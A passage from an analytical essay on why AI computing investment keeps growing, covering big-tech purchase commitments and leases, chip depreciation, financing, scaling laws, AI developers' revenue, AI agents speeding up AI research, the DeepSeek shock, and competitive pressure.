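| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 135–145 | −2.1 in the quarter |

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion a year in twelve months. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports Amazon's shortfall. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet spent 121 per cent of its operating cash on property and equipment, despite making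 a large profit. Of the four, only Microsoft still earns more cash than it spends, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026).

None of the four companies has published a spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese ones, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

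Companies can change their spending plans without penalty. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) notes that Microsoft had forecast spending of more than $50 billion for the third quarter. Microsoft has since cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because other firms delivered capacity late. How much of next year's spending the companies could still cancel depends on the contracts they have signed.

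### What the companies have signed

A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for equipment, power or buildings that the supplier has not yet delivered. Companies do not list it among their debts, because they owe nothing if the supplier fails to deliver, but they disclose it in the notes to their quarterly filings.

Many power contracts are "take-or-pay": the buyer pays for a minimum amount of electricity whether or not it uses it. Suppose a company contracts for 100 megawatts at $60 a megawatt-hour, with a minimum of 80 per cent. It owes about $42 million a year even if the data centre stands empty. Using power up to the minimum adds nothing to the bill, so once the company has signed, it has a reason to use the machines. If the contract has ten years left and a termination fee of $150 million, the company can leave for much less than the $420 million it would otherwise owe.

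Companies report leases that have not yet begun separately from their purchase commitments. A company often agrees to rent a data centre that someone else is still building, and the rent starts when the owner hands over the building. Meta, for example, has committed to provide 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas. It will then rent the buildings, from 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

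*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a guide on the website Second Order, compares what three of the companies disclosed in their filings for 30 September 2026. Microsoft's filing gave no total.

| | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments ($ billion) | 924.4 | 454.5 | 159.6 for property and equipment; 94.8 for energy, content and software |
| Due soon ($ billion) | 213.4 within a year | 121.4 in 2027 | 63.9 in 2027, for property and equipment |
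| Leases not yet begun ($ billion) | 130.5 | 355.7 | 164.9 |
| Amount counted where price or volume can vary | The maximum | The minimum | The minimum |
| Open purchase orders | Included | Only if Meta cannot cancel them | Left out if Amazon can generally cancel them |

Adding these figures together would be a mistake because the companies calculate them differently. If all three signed identical contracts to buy between $2 billion and $10 billion of servers, Alphabet would report $10 billion, while Meta and Amazon would each report $2 billion. Alphabet's total also includes video rights, and Meta's includes smart glasses and virtual-reality headsets. The payments also fall due at different times. Lease payments may be spread over 30 years, while most chip orders fall due much sooner.

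Adding them would also count some construction twice. If Meta agrees to rent computing from a cloud company, and that company orders servers to provide it, both report a commitment although only one set of servers will exist. Bloomberg nevertheless added up the commitments of these companies, Microsoft and Oracle. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's total, which includes $1.3 trillion in leases. The total is a fair indication of scale but is little help in estimating how much spending any company could avoid.

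### How much of Amazon's 2027 spending is fixed

Amazon is the easiest company to estimate because it reports commitments for property and equipment separately and year by year. It already owes $63.9 billion for 2027. Those contracts would account for 29 per cent of its capital expenditure that year if spending stayed at its 2026 level of $220 billion, 23 per cent if spending rose by a quarter to $275 billion, and 17 per cent if spending grew by 72 per cent, as it did in 2026.

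This measure understates how much of Amazon's spending is already settled. It implies that the board could still decide on more than 70 per cent of the company's 2027 spending. But Amazon's commitments for the last quarter of 2026 came to only $14 billion, after it had spent about $76 billion in the quarter before, and it could hardly have cut its spending by four-fifths at a few weeks' notice. Some equipment has presumably arrived already and appears in the accounts as an unpaid bill rather than as a commitment. Amazon also has orders that it could cancel but probably wouldn't with builders already on site, for the same reason that a company should usually finish a half-built data centre.

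Amazon also has obligations to its customers. According to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, customers of its cloud business, AWS, have signed contracts for $578 billion of services it has yet to provide. Amazon needs data centres to provide them, so fulfilling these contracts will require some spending beyond what its purchase contracts already commit it to. Outsiders can't tell how much, because some of those customers will use existing data centres.

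Alphabet's filing, by contrast, overstates how much of its capital spending is already fixed. It lists $213.4 billion of payments due within a year, more than the company planned to spend on property and equipment in 2026. But that figure includes the maximum amounts under flexible contracts, as well as items such as content and energy that are not capital expenditure. The fixed share for both companies is probably well above Amazon's 29 per cent and well below 100.

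### What happens after 2027

Amazon's commitments for property and equipment fall quickly after the first year.

| Year | Already owed ($ billion) | Share of spending if it stays at $220 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 63.9 | 29% |
| 2028 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 2029 | 25.4 | 12% |
| 2030 | 28.9 | 13% |
| Later | 2.2 | – |

If Amazon signed no new contracts, nearly nine-tenths of its current rate of spending would be uncommitted by 2028. The committed share stays high only because companies keep signing new contracts. Alphabet's commitments stood at $811 billion at the end of June, according to Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*, and grew by $113 billion in the next three months. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) reports that the amount Meta has committed to pay in 2027 rose from $81.7 billion to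 $121.4 billion over the same three months. About a third of Meta's commitments for 2027 thus come from decisions it made in a single recent quarter.

Earlier decisions may have encouraged some of these commitments, since a company that has leased an empty building needs chips to put in it. But Meta's commitments grew far faster than the need to complete old projects could explain. At the end of March it had $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $237.7 billion of purchase commitments. Six months later, both totals had roughly doubled.

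Alphabet is committed for longer. After the first year it still owes up to $711 billion, and it expects to make most of the payments under its long-term supply agreements by the end of 2031. Paying the whole $711 billion by then would average about $167 billion a year, not far below its capital expenditure in 2026. Alphabet could therefore find it hard to cut its spending much before 2032, unless the contracts are flexible. But these contracts would only keep its spending roughly level, so Alphabet would have to sign more for spending to keep growing.

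### How long chips last

The Goldman Sachs report *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) gives the usual estimate of an AI chip's useful life as four to six years, compared with about 20 years for a data centre building and 25 or more for power equipment. Most of the money goes on chips and other short-lived equipment. At Microsoft they accounted for about three-quarters of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure.

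Chip lifetimes are uncertain because newer chips do much more work for the same money, and Nvidia brings out a new design every year. An operator that pays $50,000 for a chip and spreads the cost over five years records an expense of $10,000 a year. If a better chip makes the old one uneconomic to run after three years, the operator still has $20,000 of cost to record for a chip it no longer uses. But Lee and Greenbaum found that rents for Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips were still high enough to suggest a life of five or six years or more. Those rents may have been high because of a shortage, with customers renting whatever they could get.

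An industry that has grown quickly has mostly young equipment, so at first it needs to replace very little. Suppose a company buys half as many chips again each year, and each chip lasts five years. The number it retires this year, as a fraction of the number it buys, is

$$\frac{1}{1.5^5} \approx 0.13.$$

The other 87 per cent of the chips the company buys this year add to its total. If it decided to stop growing, it could cut its purchases by 80 per cent next year and still have as many chips as before. Its replacement bill would then rise every year, and in the fifth year it would have to buy as many chips as it did in its last year of growth. A company in this position can save a great deal of money at once by not expanding, but a few years later it has to decide whether to spend heavily again to stay the same size.

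An existing building reduces the cost of installing new chips. On Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions, one megawatt of electricity runs about 280 of the latest Nvidia chips, which cost about $22 million with their servers. A new building for them costs $15 million and new power supply $2.5 million, so filling a new site costs about $40 million a megawatt, compared with $22 million for refilling an old one. Chips might be worth buying for an existing building even when the expected return would not justify a new one. Past construction therefore influences the next purchase, though the owner can still decline. That influence may weaken, because developers are finding that data centres they designed less than two years ago cannot supply enough power and cooling for the newest chips.

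Accounting can also make old decisions look cheaper. In July 2026, Microsoft began spreading the cost of its data centres over a longer period, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). This reduces the expense it reports each year but not the money it has paid.

### Who depends on the payments

Hughes described systems in which many organisations come to depend on continued growth. Contracts for AI computing create this dependence very quickly, because one company's commitment to pay becomes another's expected income.

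Alphabet's long-term agreements reserve suppliers' production capacity up to 2032. A chip or memory maker that expands its factories to meet such an order takes on costs of its own, and will want further orders to keep the factories busy. Lee and Greenbaum expect memory makers to add capacity until high prices return to normal. If memory makers do, and buyers then order less, they will have specialised plant and too little work for it, as BASF did after the armistice.

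Power companies face a similar risk over a longer period. Alphabet's energy contracts last from three to 26 years, with payments up to 2054, so the longest will outlast several generations of chips. Alphabet has also guaranteed $22.8 billion of payments, mainly so that its future power suppliers can order equipment with long delivery times. Delays can be expensive for the buyer, because a take-or-pay contract may start before the data centre is ready. The Japanese investment company SoftBank has recorded a loss of about ¥597 billion on advances for power equipment, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), and has not yet reported any rent from the sites.

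Lenders hesitate to finance a building for a young AI company that may not survive to pay the rent, so Alphabet now guarantees the payments of many such tenants. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that these guarantees rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion nine months later, and that Alphabet has promised another $27.7 billion. If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet pays instead and may use the building itself or rent it to someone else.

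Such a guarantee allows construction that lenders would otherwise refuse to fund, and it costs Alphabet nothing unless the tenant fails. But tenants are most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, and Alphabet would then have to take over buildings when it had least use for them. Some lenders and investors are more cautious. The investment firm Brookfield is helping the South Korean internet company Naver build 200 megawatts of AI computing, and releases money as tenants sign up. So far one customer has taken about 20 megawatts.

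Specialist cloud companies rent out AI computing to large buyers and can borrow from banks against the contracts. Much of Meta's $454.5 billion is for computing from other firms' data centres. A cloud company that borrows against a Meta contract needs Meta's payments to repay the loan. If Meta declined to renew, the cloud company would still have the debt and would have to find another customer.

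AI developers are often customers of the large companies that own shares in them. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $278.5 billion for computing, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to its November 2026 prospectus as summarised by Second Order. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, which accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's $92.3 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Alphabet owns a minority share of Crux AI, a computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Alphabet has promised to guarantee $10 billion of Crux AI's rent and expects to receive $16.8 billion from the venture under a contract described in Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

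These arrangements probably make construction less sensitive to small setbacks. If an AI developer is short of money for a few months, a cloud company that owns shares in it and needs its business has two reasons to lend it more or give it time to pay. But the same links could make the industry contract faster after a large setback. If a major developer failed, its cloud company would lose an important customer and the value of its shares at the same time, while still owing money for the buildings and chips it had ordered to serve that developer. The cloud company's own suppliers would then lose orders too.

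### Raising the money

When the large companies paid for data centres out of their own earnings, their managers could expand without outside approval. Three of the four now spend more than they take in, so they have to raise some of the money from outsiders. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. A year earlier, it was using spare cash to buy back its own shares.

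Meta announced share and other offerings of about $35 billion in October, and Second Order reports that it plans a $60 billion share programme after that. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell chips to Meta or help design them, together expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $5 billion of the offerings, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). If they bought, they would be helping a customer pay for their own products.

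Investors have begun to charge for the risk. Meta's shares fell by as much as 7.1 per cent on the day it disclosed its latest commitments, according to 信報's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*. The cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record 1.193 per cent a year, or about $119,000 for every $10 million. That is still not very expensive, and Meta could go on borrowing.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that the offering came to about $81 billion, the largest on record. The full amount would cover less than 30 per cent of the minimum the company must pay its three cloud suppliers, so the rest will have to come from revenue or further fundraising.

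This dependence on outside money gives more people a chance to stop the growth. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares in November owes nothing more, unlike Victorian holders of partly paid railway shares, who had to pay more when the company called for it. A company that wants to raise more money to expand therefore has to persuade investors again each time. But investors have only limited influence. Meta has created a new class of shares without votes, so anyone who buys them can object to its plans only by selling. And once a company has borrowed, it owes interest whether or not it still believes in the project, which gives it a reason to keep the data centre busy.

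### What the contracts leave open

A company that wants less computing than it has ordered can often reduce what it owes. Alphabet can end some of its guarantees by making a payment. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing over five years, on top of its other commitments, but will owe less if the provider sells that capacity to someone else. Companies can also rent out computing they don't need. SpaceX, which trains its own AI models, rents about half its computing to others.

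Resale is easy at present because computing is scarce. AWS says it has sold its capacity into 2028, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers take new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. One company could probably leave the business now without losing very much. If several tried to leave together because demand had fallen, they would compete for the same few tenants, and getting out of a contract would become very expensive. A sale also only transfers the commitment to the buyer. The data centre still opens, so the total amount of computing stays the same.

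Companies that are bound to pay for computing are not bound to train larger models with it. Developers can use much of the same equipment to answer customers' questions, and older chips suit many of these tasks well. Lee and Greenbaum think that the balance between training and serving customers has little effect on how much the industry must invest, but that it affects how soon the investment earns money. Anthropic could honor all its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft without ever training a model larger than its current ones, if enough customers wanted to use those models.

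If there were too few customers, the contracts would start to affect training, because developers would have idle chips they still had to pay for. A chip that costs $80,500 and lasts five years costs about $44 a day whether or not it is used, and running it takes about $5 of electricity a day at $60 a megawatt-hour. A developer with spare chips could therefore use them for a larger training run at roughly a tenth of the normal computing cost, or less if a take-or-pay contract had already covered the electricity. AI researchers with idle chips would be in much the same position as BASF's engineers after the First World War, and many of them would like to try a larger model. While customers are waiting for capacity, though, a larger run means giving up the revenue the developer could earn by renting out the chips or using them to serve customers.

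## Do results, revenue and belief in scaling keep computing growth going?

Existing contracts cover much of what the large companies will spend in 2027, but they don't explain why those companies keep signing larger ones. Three feedback loops might explain it, though each depends on something that could fail. First, developers build larger models because they expect them to be better, and good results strengthen that expectation. Second, better models attract customers, whose use requires more capacity and helps pay for it. Third, AI systems now do some AI research, which uses compute and may lead to better systems.

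### How predictable improvement encouraged larger models

In January 2020, a team at OpenAI that included the physicist Jared Kaplan published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. A model gives a probability to every fragment that might come next. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. When neither model size nor data held training back, loss fell smoothly as compute $C$ increased:

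$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}.$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant the team fitted to its measurements. Ten times the compute cuts the predicted loss by about 11 per cent, because $10^{-0.05}$ is about 0.89. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right fragment a probability of 13.5 per cent. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.78 and raise that probability to 16.8 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

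The regular relationship between scale and loss was valuable because a developer could train several cheap models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. The curve did not show which skills would appear at a given loss, or what customers would pay for them.

In 2022, researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind revised the law by separating the loss that can be reduced from the loss that always remains because nobody could predict every word of a text. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate from DeepMind's figures that halving the reducible loss, and with it a model's error rate on a task, takes roughly 90 times the compute. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of four to five times a year, compute increases 90-fold in about three years. Better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute. Whitfill,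 Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to increasing compute about 3.5-fold a year, which would shorten the three years to about 20 months.

Halving a model's error rate may be worth 90 times the compute to some users but not to others. Fogelson and colleagues compare a software engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours with one who wants to hand over the longest possible job. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps and any mistake ruins the job. It has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. If its error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing one of 138 steps. The first engineer may not pay extra for steps that are 99.5 per cent reliable instead of 99, but the second can delegate jobs twice as long.

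Since 2024, developers have also scaled up a different kind of training, which rewards a model for correct answers. OpenAI used it to train o1, released that September, which works through a problem in writing before answering. o1's score on a hard school mathematics exam rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute used for this training or the compute o1 used to work through the problems.

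Khatri and colleagues studied such training more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising with compute and then levelling off at a ceiling that was higher for some training methods than others. More compute therefore improves a model only up to a point, after which the developer needs a better method or harder problems. Longer thinking also uses more compute per answer, so a company that improves its models this way needs more chips to serve the same customers.

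### Can a technical trend make itself true?

OpenAI's founders believed in scaling before they had such measurements. In *AI’s Scale*, an essay for the London Review of Books, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) describes an "imperative" to increase scale and traces it to how researchers interpreted their own history. For decades most of them thought neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, were unpromising. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate 40 per cent below that of its best conventional rival. It ran on two Nvidia graphics chips in a student's bedroom. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its creators, concluded that earlier networks had mostly been too small.

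Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has recalled an almost "religious" belief at the company that scaling would keep bringing improvement. In MacKenzie's account, the 2020 result gave the company evidence for what it already believed. MacKenzie also notes that Altman describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, which means diminishing returns. He suggests that companies carry on regardless because they may think the company with the best model, even by a small margin, will take most of the market, or because they may hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to general intelligence.

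In an essay he reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie argued that a technological trajectory can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since it persists partly because technologists believe it will.

Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chip companies came to use the trend as a schedule. A firm designing a product for three years ahead assumed that its rivals would have smaller components by then, so it needed them too. From the early 1990s the American industry published a roadmap that listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve by each date, and which problems remained unsolved. Makers of lenses, chemicals and machinery knew where to direct their research, and could expect customers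 for the results.

The shared belief coordinated investment, but it could not keep every part of the trend going, because a belief like this can fulfil itself only while progress is physically possible and someone can pay for it. From about 2005, chips ran too hot for designers to keep raising their speed as components shrank. In 2016 the industry published the last edition of the international roadmap that had replaced the American one. Components have kept shrinking since then, but more slowly and at greater expense.

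AI developers, chip makers and power companies now coordinate in a similar way. A developer that expects larger training runs reserves chips years ahead, the chip maker expands, and rivals take the expansion as a sign that larger runs are coming. A shortage of good data might lead to disappointing training runs, which would weaken the belief in scaling. MacKenzie quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that compute is growing while the supply of human writing on the internet is not. Computer-generated text may not make up the shortfall. Much of the Maltese online, for example, is poor machine translation, and a specialist told MacKenzie that training on all the available Maltese text gives a much worse model than training on a carefully chosen part.

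Belief also affects which alternatives anyone tests. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Researchers knew the main method for training neural networks in the 1980s, but it became practical at scale only when they ran it on graphics chips developed for video games. Chip makers then designed new chips around neural networks, so ideas that need a different kind of calculation are now slow and expensive to try. Good results from scaling therefore show that it works, but not that it works better than methods that never received comparable support. The hardware lottery is closer to Arthur's lock-in than to momentum, since it affects which kind of model developers build more than how much compute they use.

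### Customers who pay for capacity

Suppose a developer pays $10 billion a year for computing capacity, has no other costs, and sells the use of it for $15 billion. The developer can spend the $5 billion surplus on 50 per cent more capacity. If customers will buy the extra at the same price, it can grow by 50 per cent a year without outside money. But if competition forces its prices down by a third, revenue only covers the existing capacity, and any expansion depends on investors.

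Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO*). That was 45 per cent more than in the second quarter of 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). At the end of October, its annualised revenue, which is what it would receive in a year if recent revenue continued at the same rate, was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

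OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. The two developers together take in roughly $130 billion a year, while the four largest builders of data centres had capital expenditure of more than $210 billion in a single quarter. Those builders have other customers and other large businesses, but they are still doing much of the construction in anticipation of revenue that nobody has earned yet.

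Developers have often lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. When OpenAI launched a coding model in September 2025, it ran the model more slowly than intended so that its chips could serve more users, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Its president, Greg Brockman, was still discussing scarce compute in interviews in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Amazon's cloud business is still sold out.

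A shortage shows that customers want more at current prices, but those prices may be too low to last. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter at $13.5 billion. A comparison with Anthropic's revenue in Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion. OpenAI therefore had costs of about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Some of those costs were for research and training, so it may still earn more from each answer than the answer costs to produce. But investors as well as customers are paying for its expansion.

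OpenAI's revenue growth has reportedly stalled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20 per cent below the company's expectations. Revenue had grown by about half between the second and third quarters, and in October the press reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

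People close to OpenAI partly blamed the stall in revenue on GPT-6.2, a model that several early testers disliked. The model can explain only part of the stall, because revenue had already been flat for weeks when OpenAI released it on 17 November. That day, Altman called the new models very clever but conceded that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make them easier to use. More compute can therefore produce a more capable model without bringing in more money, so the revenue loop can fail while the scaling laws still hold.

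Cheaper models could also break the loop. Fogelson and colleagues note that models anyone can download often match expensive ones within a year. Customers like their first engineer, who only needs a model that is good enough, would then have little reason to pay for the newest one. The loop would depend on customers like the second engineer, who can always use a model that handles longer jobs.

The industry's customers may still want as much computing when one company stalls. Google and Amazon had just released well-received models, and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October was about 20 per cent above its average for the third quarter. If users moved from OpenAI to its rivals, the rivals now need the chips.

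OpenAI can also afford to continue for some time. Huxiu reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 per cent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last about three years at this rate.

Anthropic depends more on further growth. It has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue of $81 billion in October. If revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would pass $106 billion within months, but Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

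### AI systems that do AI research

OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October these agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. An unknown part of these gains may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for the software that serves models.

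The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The figure was a little over $600 in mid-August, according to an earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes much the same trend.

This is still a small part of OpenAI's computing. A thousand researchers who each used $2,400 of computing a day for 250 days would use $600 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the company's costs at their third-quarter rate. Six more monthly doublings would multiply that by 64, to about $38 billion a year. Unless the doubling stops soon, research by AI systems will become one of the main uses of compute.

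Agents also start experiments, which need chips of their own. In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, although the company also had more compute by then. The September report calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as agents remove other obstacles. If a researcher used to spend a week writing the code for an experiment and an agent writes it in an hour, she may spend the rest of the week waiting for chips.

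The loop closes only if this work produces better models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind that model. They said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to generate important ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the previous rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

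The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. That matters because AI researchers could in principle replace compute instead of using more of it. Whitfill and colleagues assume they can't. In their model, better algorithms come only from experiments that use compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of task that AI systems can complete. They applied this model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, and estimated that AI systems would have a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks in 2033 instead of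 2029. If METR is right, progress can accelerate without a matching acceleration in compute, at least on tasks with clear answers. A developer could then improve its models with fewer extra chips, though it might buy the chips anyway to improve its models even faster.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that researchers readily find uses for spare compute. The company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to them for one kind of training fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. They needed about a week to do this, whereas BASF's engineers took several years to find new uses for their high-pressure equipment.

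### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million in chip rental. The figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the further training that produced R1, but many investors concluded that good models no longer required enormous amounts of compute. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history.

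The large companies did not cut their plans. Meta had announced three days before the fall that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and confirmed the plan two days after the fall. Microsoft kept to its plan to spend $80 billion in the year to June. In early February Alphabet announced spending of $75 billion, over 40 per cent more than in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. All of them spent more than they had planned. Over the calendar year Meta spent about $72 billion, Alphabet $91 billion and Amazon around $130 billion.

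This would count as momentum only if the executives believed their returns had fallen, and they said the opposite. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked the Jevons paradox, the economist William Stanley Jevons's observation in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If each answer takes 90 per cent less compute, total compute doubles if people ask for 20 times as many answers, but halves if they ask for only five times as many. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's saving was roughly what one would expect from the steady improvement of algorithms.

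Both men had an interest in saying so, but their companies also invested as if it were true, and demand grew more than enough to use the new capacity. Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June 2025. The news turned out not to be bad for the companies that ignored it, so the shock is weak evidence of momentum.

The belief in scaling cannot guide decisions about how much to build, because it supports construction whatever the news. When DeepSeek needed far less compute than expected, executives concluded that everyone must build more. They could have concluded the same if it had needed ten times as much as expected.

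### When larger models disappointed

A month after the DeepSeek shock, scaling produced a poor result. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, and charged developers 30 times as much per word of input as for its standard model, GPT-4o. Most users found the improvement modest, and within five months OpenAI had withdrawn the model from its developer service. This should have slowed spending on compute if spending simply followed results, whereas belief in scaling alone should have led OpenAI to build a still larger model of the same kind.

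OpenAI and its competitors put more of their compute into reasoning training, which o1 had already shown to work. They responded to evidence about how to use compute but hardly questioned whether to use more. The change also altered what belief in scaling meant. In 2020 scaling meant larger models and more text, and by 2025 it also meant more training on solving problems and more computation to produce each answer. If developers can redefine scaling after each disappointment, they never have to conclude that it has failed.

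Still, the new methods worked, which was not guaranteed. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and in October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. A company with results like these doesn't need special faith in scaling to order more chips. Belief matters more for how far ahead of results companies will spend. OpenAI, which spends more than twice what it earns, is relying heavily on that belief.

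AI developers have had about fourteen years of success since AlexNet, so if results stopped, they might be as slow to accept it as the utility managers were. But OpenAI's investors are already more cautious. The company lowered the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by early November it had raised only about $11 billion. On 4 December, as the reports of OpenAI's stalled revenue spread, shares in CoreWeave fell by 12 per cent. Nvidia's fell by 8 per cent, though a Senate hearing on its chief executive the day before had also hurt them.

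## Does competition leave any company or country free to slow down?

A company that no longer believes in scaling may still order more chips, because a rival that does believe in it could otherwise overtake it. The company also can't stop the growth of AI computing by holding back alone. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that this kind of competition explains much of what earlier writers had attributed to autonomous technology.

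### How competition narrows the choice

Dafoe accepts the image of an invention as an open door, but in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours he added that military and economic competition "forces us through". Every way of life needs resources, and groups compete for them through trade and sometimes war. When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours eventually have to copy it or fall behind.

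Suppose ten countries have economies of equal size, and one adopts a technology that makes it grow by 2 per cent a year while the others stand still. After a century, it produces about 45 per cent of the ten countries' combined output, up from 10 per cent. The technology's share of the economy has grown this much even though the other nine countries freely refused it throughout. If the adopter spends some of its wealth on weapons, the others may no longer be able to refuse.

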